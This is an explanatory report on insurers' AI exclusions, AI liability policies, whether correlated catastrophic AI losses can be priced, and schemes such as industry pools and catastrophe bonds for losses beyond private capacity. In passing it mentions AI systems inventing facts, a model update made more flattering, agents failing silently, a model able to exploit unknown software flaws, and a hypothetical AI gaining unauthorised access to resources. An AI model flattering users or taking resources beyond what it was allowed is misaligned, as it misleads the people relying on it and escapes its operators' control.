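# Can catastrophic AI risks be insured? Insurers' AI exclusions and the debate over uninsurable losses

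## Finding out whether an AI loss is covered

Businesses buy liability insurance so that an insurer will pay when someone sues them. Until recently, insurers handled claims related to artificial intelligence (AI) under standard policies that did not mention AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to add AI exclusions to their policies. An exclusion is wording that removes a named kind of loss from cover, and these would apply to claims connected with AI systems such as chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

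AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a wide-ranging technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was already suing Google for at least $110 million over a false statement in an AI-generated search summary, and a Canadian tribunal had made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The specialist insurer Mosaic declined to insure the output of large language models, which it called "a black box", according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a single AI provider's mistake.

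AIG wanted the option of using its exclusions, but it also told the regulators that it had "no plans to implement" them immediately. Much of the later news coverage left out that remark, which matters for every count of exclusions below.

### The few terms that matter

A liability insurer collects a premium from each customer and promises to pay damages, and usually legal costs, up to a maximum called the policy limit. This works as long as most customers have no claim in a given year. To protect itself against a bad year, the insurer buys reinsurance, which passes part of its risk to another insurer. Insurers worry more about accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes claims on many policies at once, than about a single large claim.

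Insurers use "catastrophic loss" to mean a rare loss of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, a lower threshold than most people have in mind when they talk about an AI catastrophe. Kalinich's $400 million case would qualify, and he thought the industry could pay for it.

### Which policy might respond

A company of any size holds several policies, so the first step is to find the one that the loss triggers. Commercial general liability is the basic policy. Its Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage to others, and its Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Technology errors and omissions (E&O) insurance pays when a firm's technology service fails a client. Cyber insurance covers security incidents and data breaches, and directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers claims against a company's managers.

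AI losses do not fit neatly into one of these types of policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests D&O or cyber cover for a company that overstated what its AI could do, and cyber, technology E&O or general liability cover for a dispute over biometric data. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that a cyber policy usually will not cover losses from a chatbot making something up, because nobody broke into anything. Fraud is even harder to place. When criminals used a deepfake of the chief financial officer to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, the loss did not clearly belong under crime insurance, cyber insurance or the add-ons for social engineering, and a company in that position cannot count on any one of them to pay in full.

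The relevant policy will treat AI losses in one of three ways. Affirmative cover expressly names AI-caused losses and sets its own triggers and limits for them. An exclusion removes them from cover. If the wording does neither, the policy provides silent cover. The insurer is then exposed to AI losses it has not priced, and the customer cannot be sure of being paid. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains why silent cover is awkward to argue about. AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed, or just part of the background, and each description can lead to a different policy.

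American courts generally help policyholders by reading grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, and an insurer may have to defend a whole lawsuit even if only some of its allegations concern AI. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the policyholder therefore has a fair chance of winning an argument for cover, though perhaps only after a year or two of litigation.

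Insurers faced similar uncertainty over cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine into the networks of multinational companies, and several of them claimed for the damage under their property policies. The drug maker Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war, because Western governments had blamed the Russian military. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London, the marketplace where specialist insurers share large risks, had acted against "silent cyber", where a policy doesn't say whether it covers cyber losses. According to Leung and colleagues, from 2020 it required property policies to either include or exclude those losses explicitly. A separate market in cyber insurance grew alongside the exclusions. Gretchen Hoff Varner of the law firm Covington (2026) thinks insurers are taking the same approach to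 AI, and that it gives them a chance to sell more insurance.

### What the exclusions remove

Two families of wording dominate the discussion. The more widespread comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers. One estimate in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* has ISO forms underlying roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies. ISO published three optional AI exclusions in July 2025 for use from 1 January 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprinted them in full, and they are short:

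- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed operations, which pays for harm that a firm's goods or finished work cause later.

All three define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. A chatbot that picks from scripted answers falls outside the definition. A model that produces a credit score is harder to classify, since an insurer could argue that a score is a "response". The definition also doesn't distinguish a company's own model from one it rents.

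W. R. Berkley's form PC 51380, which the company calls an "absolute" exclusion, goes much further. Berkley wrote it for D&O, E&O and fiduciary policies, the last of which protect people who run employee benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse, a blog for insurance customers, breaks it into four parts. The first excludes claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. The others exclude claims over statements about AI, breaches of AI law, and demands to investigate or monitor AI risks. The form's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system" and does not require the system to generate content, so a spam filter could meet it.

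The first part also applies to AI use "by any person or entity", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, the trade association of independent insurance agents. Read literally, the exclusion extends to a stranger's use of AI against the policyholder. Because an alleged use is enough, a defendant could lose its cover over a plaintiff's unproven accusation. The trade magazine Rough Notes argues that because most software now contains AI, such a clause would void almost everything the customer had paid for. A court might reject this literal reading because it would remove so much of the cover.

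Suppose a garden-equipment retailer runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model from an outside vendor. A shopper asks about a rival store, the chatbot falsely says the store's owner is facing fraud charges, and the rival sues the retailer for defamation.

| Wording | Policy it modifies | Result for the defamation claim |
|---|---|---|
| None (silent cover) | General liability | Coverage B probably pays, subject to the policy's other exclusions |
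| CG 40 47 | General liability | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | No cover |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | No change: this policy never paid for defamation |
| PC 51380 | D&O, E&O, fiduciary | No cover under these policies; general liability unaffected |

Small changes in the facts can change which exclusions apply. If the chatbot instead tells the shopper to mix two chemicals and the fumes injure her, CG 40 47 still excludes the claim, but CG 40 48 does not. If shareholders later sue the directors for having praised the chatbot's accuracy, the claim falls under D&O insurance. The ISO forms don't apply there, but the second part of Berkley's exclusion does, and it rules out coverage.

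The hardest cases depend on the phrase "arising out of". Suppose a retailer's employee asks a language model for a draft newsletter, rewrites most of it, and adds the false sentence about the rival herself. AI helped produce the newsletter but played no part in the defamation. The ISO forms set no minimum for how much AI must have contributed. The broker Gallagher advises in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could then find a later claim on that job excluded. Policyholders can point to the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly, and ProgramBusiness adds that cover may survive where the injury could have happened without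 AI. On that basis, the newsletter case looks winnable for the retailer, but the contractor's case is less clear if an error in the estimate led to an accident.

PYMNTS reported that courts had not determined how broadly AI exclusions apply. Lyons (2026) still treats disputes over their scope as yet to come in *Arising Out of AI?*, a feature for the December issue of *Insurance Journal*.

### How far the exclusions have spread

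In the United States, an ordinary insurer must file a new policy form with a state's regulator before using it there. Filing is cheap, and Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that the insurer may apply to risky customers, to everyone, or to nobody. Insurers have filed many forms, but the count only measures what they are permitted to use, not how often they use it.

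Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, a marketplace that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. There had been none in mid-2025. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 of them were already in force. Each record is for a form filed in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in thirty states can account for thirty records. The count leaves out most of the "non-admitted" market, where specialist insurers sell policies without going through the usual state approval.

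The filers include some of the biggest insurers. Insuraviews, which analyses filings, found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings between January and late April 2026, with Liberty Mutual and AXA making almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's basic policy has run out. Leung and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia and Frederick Mutual to the three insurers in the original *Financial Times* story.

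Regulators have rejected few of the forms. Insuraviews reported that they had approved over 41% of filings and refused under 1% outright, with more than half still undecided at that point. PYMNTS, citing a report in *The Information*, said state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. The two figures cover different sets of insurers, so they don't necessarily conflict. When regulators did refuse, they objected to overly broad language, missing definitions of generative AI, clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend, and conflicts with new state AI laws.

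There is less evidence that insurers are using the exclusions. Some took effect in January 2026, according to PYMNTS. Some non-admitted insurers had started earlier. In *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026), the law firm Haynes Boone discussed a real-world exclusion and reminded customers that they could negotiate over such clauses. But Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have said publicly that they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that the extent of use might stay unknown at least until policies came up for renewal. A think-tank report in September found that most insurers were still silent on AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

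George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted in 2025 that 95% of insurers would adopt the ISO exclusions immediately. That has not happened, and he had a product to sell to the companies that lost cover. As of December 2026, a large share of the American market may now exclude generative AI, and some insurers do, but nobody has published a count of the policies involved. A company can check whether its policy excludes AI by looking for the form numbers on its renewal documents and reading any form it does not recognise, because some insurers have written their own.

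### What the AI policies offer

A company that has lost its silent cover can try to buy affirmative cover. The oldest product is Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, which insures an AI vendor's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform at a certain level. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of Lloyd's insurers and others, launched AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard. Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, began writing policies in January 2026.

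Testudo's policy would directly address the retailer's problem, since it explicitly covers defamation by AI output, along with bodily injury, property damage and copyright claims. The vendor that supplied the language model could not have bought the policy, because when Testudo announced it, the company declined to insure AI developers or firms that customise foundation models, saying that technology E&O policies already served them.

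The main constraint on standalone AI policies is their limits. *The Information* found policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million, at premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year. A $50 million policy would cover less than half of what Wolf River Electric is demanding from Google, and an eighth of the $400 million loss that Kalinich thought the industry could handle. A $2 million limit may be plenty for a small firm with a faulty chatbot, but none of these limits comes near the size of what insurers call a catastrophic loss.

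Traditional insurers have also added AI clauses to existing policies, but some cover less than they appear to. QBE extended cover to fines under the EU's AI Act but capped it at 2.5% of the policy limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most $250,000 towards a fine. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents, but not any event that could affect many customers at once. Contractors have fared worst, as Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-approved insurer that would replace the cover that the new exclusions remove. By contrast, businesses could already buy cyber policies when insurers excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

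Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 AI threats, from invented facts to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, a total of 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each combination from public documents. They found no public position for 969 of them. Of the remaining 461, they coded 52.7% as affirmative, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded.

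This does not show that AI cover is the norm, because the study codes insurers' public statements. It does not test contracts and has no data on paid claims. If a product page named a threat such as "hallucination", the coders marked it affirmative, even though the contract's definitions might exclude that threat. The study therefore calls its affirmative share an upper bound.

The choice of products also raises the number. Fourteen of the 26 entries are AI policies or endorsements and only six are exclusions, so a high affirmative share was likely. The coders also counted CG 40 47 and its sister forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, though they acknowledged that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude far more. Every combination has equal weight, regardless of how many companies have bought the product.

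Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP sells risk evidence to underwriters, had the opposite impression. She said in November 2026 that insurers were writing AI out of policies faster than they were writing it in (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Her view can be consistent with the study because she was talking about the policies that companies already hold, and she said most companies have not bought one of the new ones.

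## Testing whether a catastrophic AI risk can be insured and priced

An AI exclusion may only mean that an insurer wants a higher premium, or wants to sell the cover separately. It may also mean that no workable premium exists. A checklist that Baruch Berliner drew up in 1982 helps to tell these cases apart. Leung and colleagues condense his eight criteria into six and score several AI risks against them, with very different results for these two:

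| Criterion | A chatbot's false statement ("hallucination") | Failure of a model that thousands of firms share |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and size | Met | Partly met |
| Losses on different policies are independent | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is bounded | Met | Not met |
| Buyer and insurer can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
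| The loss is not deliberate, and cover does not invite carelessness | Met | Met |

The risk of a retailer's chatbot defaming a rival, as in the earlier example, passes every test. Such mistakes are usually independent from one retailer to another, the policy limit caps the payout, and several insurers already quote a price. But a quote shows only that insurers are willing to try pricing the risk, not that the price is accurate. Armilla and AIUC had sold AI liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re does not publish the losses on its older product.

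The second column covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that most companies rent rather than build. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the business market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report led by AIUC with co-authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. A bad update from any of the three can reach all its customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering, then reversed the change a week later after users complained.

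The danger is smaller because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model stops answering, but it helps much less when the model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Trout and colleagues note that agents often fail silently in this way. They still think the risk of correlated AI losses is low or manageable for now, since most deployments are narrow, but they expect that to change quickly.

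I would not draw the line between the two columns too sharply.

A hallucination can start in a shared model, so one update could make thousands of chatbots repeat the same falsehood. The resulting claims would fail the independence test, even though each would look ordinary on its own. Policy limits cap what an insurer can owe, so Leung and colleagues go too far in calling the loss unbounded because the number of users keeps growing. But the cap may still be far more than the insurer can afford.

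Human extinction can't be insured at any price, because no insurer would be left to pay and no claimant to be paid. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this, but argues that precautions against smaller disasters would also reduce the risk of extinction if the two risks are correlated. The strength of this argument for insuring smaller disasters depends on how far their causes overlap with those of extinction.

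Kevin Kalinich thinks the insurance industry could pay one loss of $400 million or $500 million, but he worries about a thousand losses at once, which Tom's Hardware quotes him calling a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". The contrast is more about whether the losses are independent than how many there are, since a thousand claims of $400,000 also total $400 million. An insurer can see a single huge exposure on a policy and cap it, but a thousand smaller policies may each look safe and still produce a ruinous total.

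### How correlation changes the premium

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a $10 million limit, so it could owe up to $10 billion. Each policy has a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full limit. In an average year, ten customers claim and the insurer pays $100 million.

If the claims are independent, a bad year is not much worse than an average one. The number of claims has a standard deviation of about 3.1. The 1-in-200-year loss, which is commonly used to test whether an insurer holds enough capital, is 19 claims, or $190 million.

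If half of each policy's risk instead comes from a shared model, each policy keeps a 0.5% chance of a claim of its own. The model also has a 1% chance each year of failing and causing full claims on 500 policies, a random half of the total, which adds back the other 0.5%. The expected loss falls by only about $250,000, because a policy cannot pay its limit twice. But the 1-in-200-year loss becomes about 502 claims, or just over $5 billion, because the model is expected to fail more often than that, once every 100 years.

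The insurer needs capital to survive such a year, and investors want a return for putting it at risk. The table assumes a return of 10% a year on the capital held above the expected loss and excludes the insurer's running costs.

| | Independent claims | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $190 million | $5.02 billion |
| Capital above the expected loss | $90 million | $4.92 billion |
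| Yearly cost of that capital | $9 million | $492 million |
| Total premium | $109 million | $592 million |
| Premium as a share of the limit | 1.1% | 5.9% |

No customer has become riskier, yet the price of a $10 million policy has gone from $109,000 to $592,000.

That rate is higher than typical premiums, which Trout puts at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology E&O. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for cover tailored to generative AI, but that is far short of paying five times as much. The largest frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, could afford such a rate. So Leung and colleagues' conclusion that no acceptable premium exists is about right for ordinary businesses but less certain for these developers.

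The example also depends on a frequency that nobody knows. If the shared failure happens once in 250 years instead of once in 100, and the customers' separate risks make up the difference, the 1-in-200-year loss drops below $200 million. The $5 billion disaster is still possible but too rare to affect that measure. Two competent underwriters who disagreed about the frequency could quote premiums of about 1% and 6%, and no realistic claims history would show which was right.

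### Whether tests can replace claims data

Insurers usually enter a new market with small limits, wait for claims to come in, and adjust their prices. With AI, claims arrive late and involve systems that customers no longer use. Lawsuits can take years, and many end in private settlements. The length of the tasks that coding agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, according to research that Trout and colleagues cite. At that rate, task length would grow eightfold over a one-year policy.

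AI models' hacking ability can also jump during a policy's term. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could patch their systems. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, shipped 423 security fixes that month with the model's help, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that priced a one-year cyber policy in January could not have learned about this hazard from past claims.

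The available figures suggest that AI failures are becoming rarer per use but more expensive. AIUC's analysis of public data found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Over the same years, notable cases went from an invented airline discount to lawsuits over deaths. Rarer but larger losses require an insurer to hold more capital, even if the average total loss stays the same.

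Today's insurance products also don't closely match recorded AI incidents. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study of 3,054 public incidents. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from a model's training data, but the study found no recorded incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products claimed to cover it.

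Trout and colleagues propose testing the insured system instead of waiting for claims. An insurer's expected loss is the chance of a failure per use, multiplied by the cost of a failure and the number of uses. Insurers would estimate the chance of a failure from performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, would help show how bad a failure could get, and older claims over similar human mistakes would help estimate its cost. The customer's records would show the number of uses. Unlike past claims, these tests measure the current system, and they can distinguish between two companies that use the same model with very different safeguards.

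Testing could work for common failures, but rare ones require far more tests. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 tasks. A company that gives the agent a million tasks a year could still have nearly a thousand serious failures annually. Laboratory tests also cannot measure how often failures lead to claims. Most never do, because someone has to suffer a loss, sue and win.

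Tests of one system also provide little evidence about whether many systems will fail together. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming mostly examines single agents, and they guess that no more than fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that emerge when agents interact. Evaluations can therefore make an individual customer's risk easier to estimate, but they don't solve the problem that customers' losses may not be independent. AIUC has a commercial interest in the proposal because it sells insurance tied to its own audits.

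### How insurers priced earlier unfamiliar risks

Mosaic's complaint that language models are a "black box" is about unpredictability rather than correlation. Insurers have faced unpredictable risks before, and Trout reviews four of them. He concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing "known unknowns" (risks they recognise but cannot measure precisely) but do badly with "unknown unknowns" (risks they never considered).

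Nuclear power is his best case. Insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, and they entered the market only after Congress provided a government backstop in 1957. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, whereas an official 1975 report had estimated one per 20,000 years. By 1992 there was enough operating history for a retrospective study, which supported the insurers' figure.

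That is impressive, but premiums cover the cost of capital as well as expected claims. In the worked example, someone who mistook the 5.9% premium for the rate of claims would overestimate the risk by a factor of six. Unless the 1981 study allowed for this, some of the insurers' apparent foresight may just have been the cost of capital. The insurers also never risked much money on their estimate. After inflation, the American nuclear pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957.

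Cyber insurance gives weaker support. NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, well below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced in such an attack. But they did well partly because silent cover in other kinds of policy took much of the damage. Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. NotPetya's insured losses were also only a tenth of the $30 billion that the insurer Coalition later estimated for a 1-in-250-year cyber event in the United States, so cyber insurers have yet to face a catastrophe on the scale they model.

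Cyber insurers then suffered heavy losses in 2020 and 2021. In a 2025 article, Trout blames the pandemic, which nobody had expected to cause a wave of cyberattacks. The 2026 report that he led attributes the jump in premiums to a surge in ransomware, which insurers might have reduced by demanding better security earlier. Both explanations can be true, but the second poses a problem for his theory, because insurers knew about ransomware and still charged too little.

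The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were the clearest failure. Insurers had typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then withdrew cover or raised prices enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. During COVID-19, life insurers coped fairly well because they had models of epidemics. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and they took large losses on business interruption policies, which replace income when a company has to close. Many thought they had excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

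Trout's distinction fits these cases, but partly because he sorts them in hindsight. Insurers knew about both terrorism and pandemics, and had already paid for terrorist attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They did not foresee how large an attack could be or what side effects a pandemic could have. Insurers writing AI policies today are in the same position, because they recognise AI risk in general but can't tell which particular mechanism they have overlooked.

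The successful insurers also limited what they covered, which protected them even if their forecasts were wrong. Trout acknowledges that policy limits shielded the nuclear pool from the worst losses and that cyber insurers relied heavily on exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. The record therefore shows that insurers can profitably price a capped share of an unfamiliar risk, but not that they can price all of it. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit if more people believed AI risks were insurable, although AIUC did not fund his article.

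Mosaic's objection is still too broad. Insurers have covered reactors and computer networks despite unpredictable risks, which suggests that unpredictability is a reason to start with low coverage limits. The correlation and size of potential losses are harder problems to solve.

### How much private insurers could pay

Trout estimates that the largest property and casualty policies provide a few billion dollars of cover. A single company might combine several to obtain as much as $20 billion, which he treats as the ceiling. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, but he roughly calculates that this capital backs $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover promised to other customers.

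No frontier developer could buy anything like $20 billion of catastrophe cover today. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover would probably be unavailable much above $500 million. The AI policies now on sale cover up to about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, though some of the group would be selling that cover.

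For the market as a whole, they expect an event costing the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without overwhelming them. They put the limit for private insurers at roughly $50 billion and call anything larger a societal-scale risk. Their examples include an AI-assisted biological attack and the September 11 attacks, with total US losses of roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Insurers paid only part of the September 11 losses, and many then stopped offering terrorism cover.

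In the meantime, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of upstream AI models. The exclusion would be hard to apply, because without detailed logs a claims adjuster often cannot tell whether the rented model or the customer's own settings caused the error. But in the worked example, excluding the shared failure lowers the 1-in-200-year loss to $120 million and the premium from 5.9% of the limit to about 0.6%. Customers keep half of their risk, including a $5 billion loss about once a century.

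## Choosing who pays for losses beyond private capacity

When an insurer excludes failures of shared AI models, the loss falls on the developer, its customers, the victims or taxpayers. Most proposals for AI disasters divide a very large loss into layers, and each payer covers the part between two amounts. The table lists five layers in the order they would pay. It draws on Leung and colleagues' comparison of possible structures and on the AI "coverage tower" that Trout and colleagues outline.

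| Layer | Problem it solves | What triggers payment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own money (its retention) | Small claims, and carelessness | A judgment or settlement | The developer goes bankrupt |
| Private insurers | A loss too large for one company | A claim that the policy covers | Limits are too low, or insurers exclude AI |
| An industry mutual or pool | Too little capital from ordinary insurers | A member's loss above its own insurance | The members run short of money together |
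| Catastrophe bonds | Too little capital in the insurance industry | An event that the bond defines | The event does not match the loss |
| Government | Losses beyond all private capital | An official decision, usually above a set loss | Politics delays payment, or the guarantee makes developers careless |

Developers already accept a small part of the first layer by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to pay some of their customers' costs in intellectual property disputes. Leung and colleagues think such promises will stay narrow, because no provider wants open-ended liability for everything its customers build. The other layers matter most when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe.

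### How the nuclear scheme divides a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the government backstop that brought insurers into American nuclear power. Trout and colleagues describe its three layers using a 2021 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The operators of all US reactors then pay up to about $13 billion between them, no matter whose reactor failed. They pay into this layer only after an accident. The country has about 95 reactors, so each operator owes at most around $140 million per reactor.

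The government is responsible for anything above that. Its layer is less definite than the other two because the Act caps the industry's liability and commits Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, but no fund exists to pay them.

Suppose an AI model causes $30 billion of damage, and layers of the same size apply:

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | 2% |
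| All frontier developers together | $13 billion | 43% |
| Government | $16.5 billion | 55% |

The insurers' layer of $500 million is realistic, since it is about equal to Trout's rough limit for the catastrophe cover a frontier developer could buy today. The developers' layer gives taxpayers most of their protection, and the government would pay nothing toward a $10 billion loss. But if the developers could produce only $3 billion of their $13 billion, the government's share of the $30 billion loss would rise to $26.5 billion.

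According to Trout and colleagues, the US government has earned a modest net revenue from the nuclear scheme. This is weak evidence that the government charged enough, because no American accident has caused losses close to the level at which its coverage begins.

### Whether a few developers could support the middle layer

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) names five major labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. If they split $13 billion evenly, each would owe $2.6 billion, about 19 times the maximum for a reactor. If the lab that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other four would owe $3.25 billion each.

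The industry as a whole could afford $13 billion. Trout and colleagues cite projections that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, or $13 billion about every twelve days. But an equal split would charge a young company as much as Google. An AI disaster would also hurt the other developers just as their payments came due, because investors would probably sell shares in all of them. A developer that depends on investors for cash might then be unable to pay, whereas a reactor operator can usually keep selling electricity after an accident at someone else's plant.

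A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could collect the money in advance. To raise $13 billion in ten years, five members would each have to pay $260 million a year, ignoring investment income. The AI Frontiers article assumes that a lab might spend about $10 million a year on catastrophe cover. At that rate, five labs would need 260 years, so a mutual would have to start with much lower limits or rely on members' promises to pay later.

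Trout and colleagues still consider a mutual promising, partly because they do not expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the capital. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by reactor operators and mainly covers damage to their own plants. Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a separate pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on covering outside victims' claims. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a mutual for developers' own losses better than one for the harm they do to others.

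*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes creating a middle layer by law. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. American states have a similar system for insurance, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that has failed.

One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer responsible for the loss spend everything it has before its rivals pay anything. But bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass the company's technology to a less careful owner. Friedman therefore also considers a fixed dollar threshold, with the rivals' contributions treated as loans that the developer must repay.

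The rule for dividing the bill is less convincing. Friedman wants safer developers to owe less, but suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training) and revenue from AI products. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before.

Friedman's outline also sets no maximum on how much a rival could owe. It cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Split among four surviving labs, a loss that size would be $4 trillion each. They could not pay that, and trying to make them would bankrupt them too. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this by capping each operator's bill, but somebody else must then pay the excess.

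### Why no catastrophe bond has an accepted trigger

Catastrophe bonds, or cat bonds, raise money from investors instead of insurers. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, which works like an insurance premium. If a specified disaster happened, the entity would use the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose some or all of it. If no such disaster happened before the bond ended, they would get their money back. A mutual's members might fail to pay after a disaster, but the bond's investors would have handed over the money in advance.

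This makes the cover expensive. The AI Frontiers article guesses that a bond would lose 2% of its value in an average year and that investors would demand another four to six times that amount for the uncertainty. The developer would pay 10% to 14% of the cover amount each year. Five labs paying $10 million each a year could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover, less than 2% of the hypothetical $30 billion loss. Replacing the $13 billion middle layer would cost them $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

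According to the article, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, especially if regulators required cover. Co-author Daniel Reti could benefit from such a market because he runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers profile. Trout and colleagues are more cautious, noting that cat bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

Before anyone can sell a bond, the two sides must agree on what counts as a disaster. The article considers three kinds of trigger:

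- A court award measures the developer's liability well, but victims and investors could wait years for a verdict.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, allows quick payment. The difficulty is choosing an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe.
- A total for AI-related losses across the industry avoids arguments over which developer was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could then pay out because of a careless one.

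Outages at a model provider are easy to observe, but Leung and colleagues point out that they may not match insured losses. A long outage might trigger the bond while causing few claims, because customers have backups. The bond would also pay nothing for a month of unnoticed wrong answers, which could cause enormous claims.

The mismatch between a bond's payment and the real loss is called basis risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. The AI Frontiers article suggests a compromise in which a technical failure would freeze the investors' money and a court would later decide whether to release it. That would reduce basis risk, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

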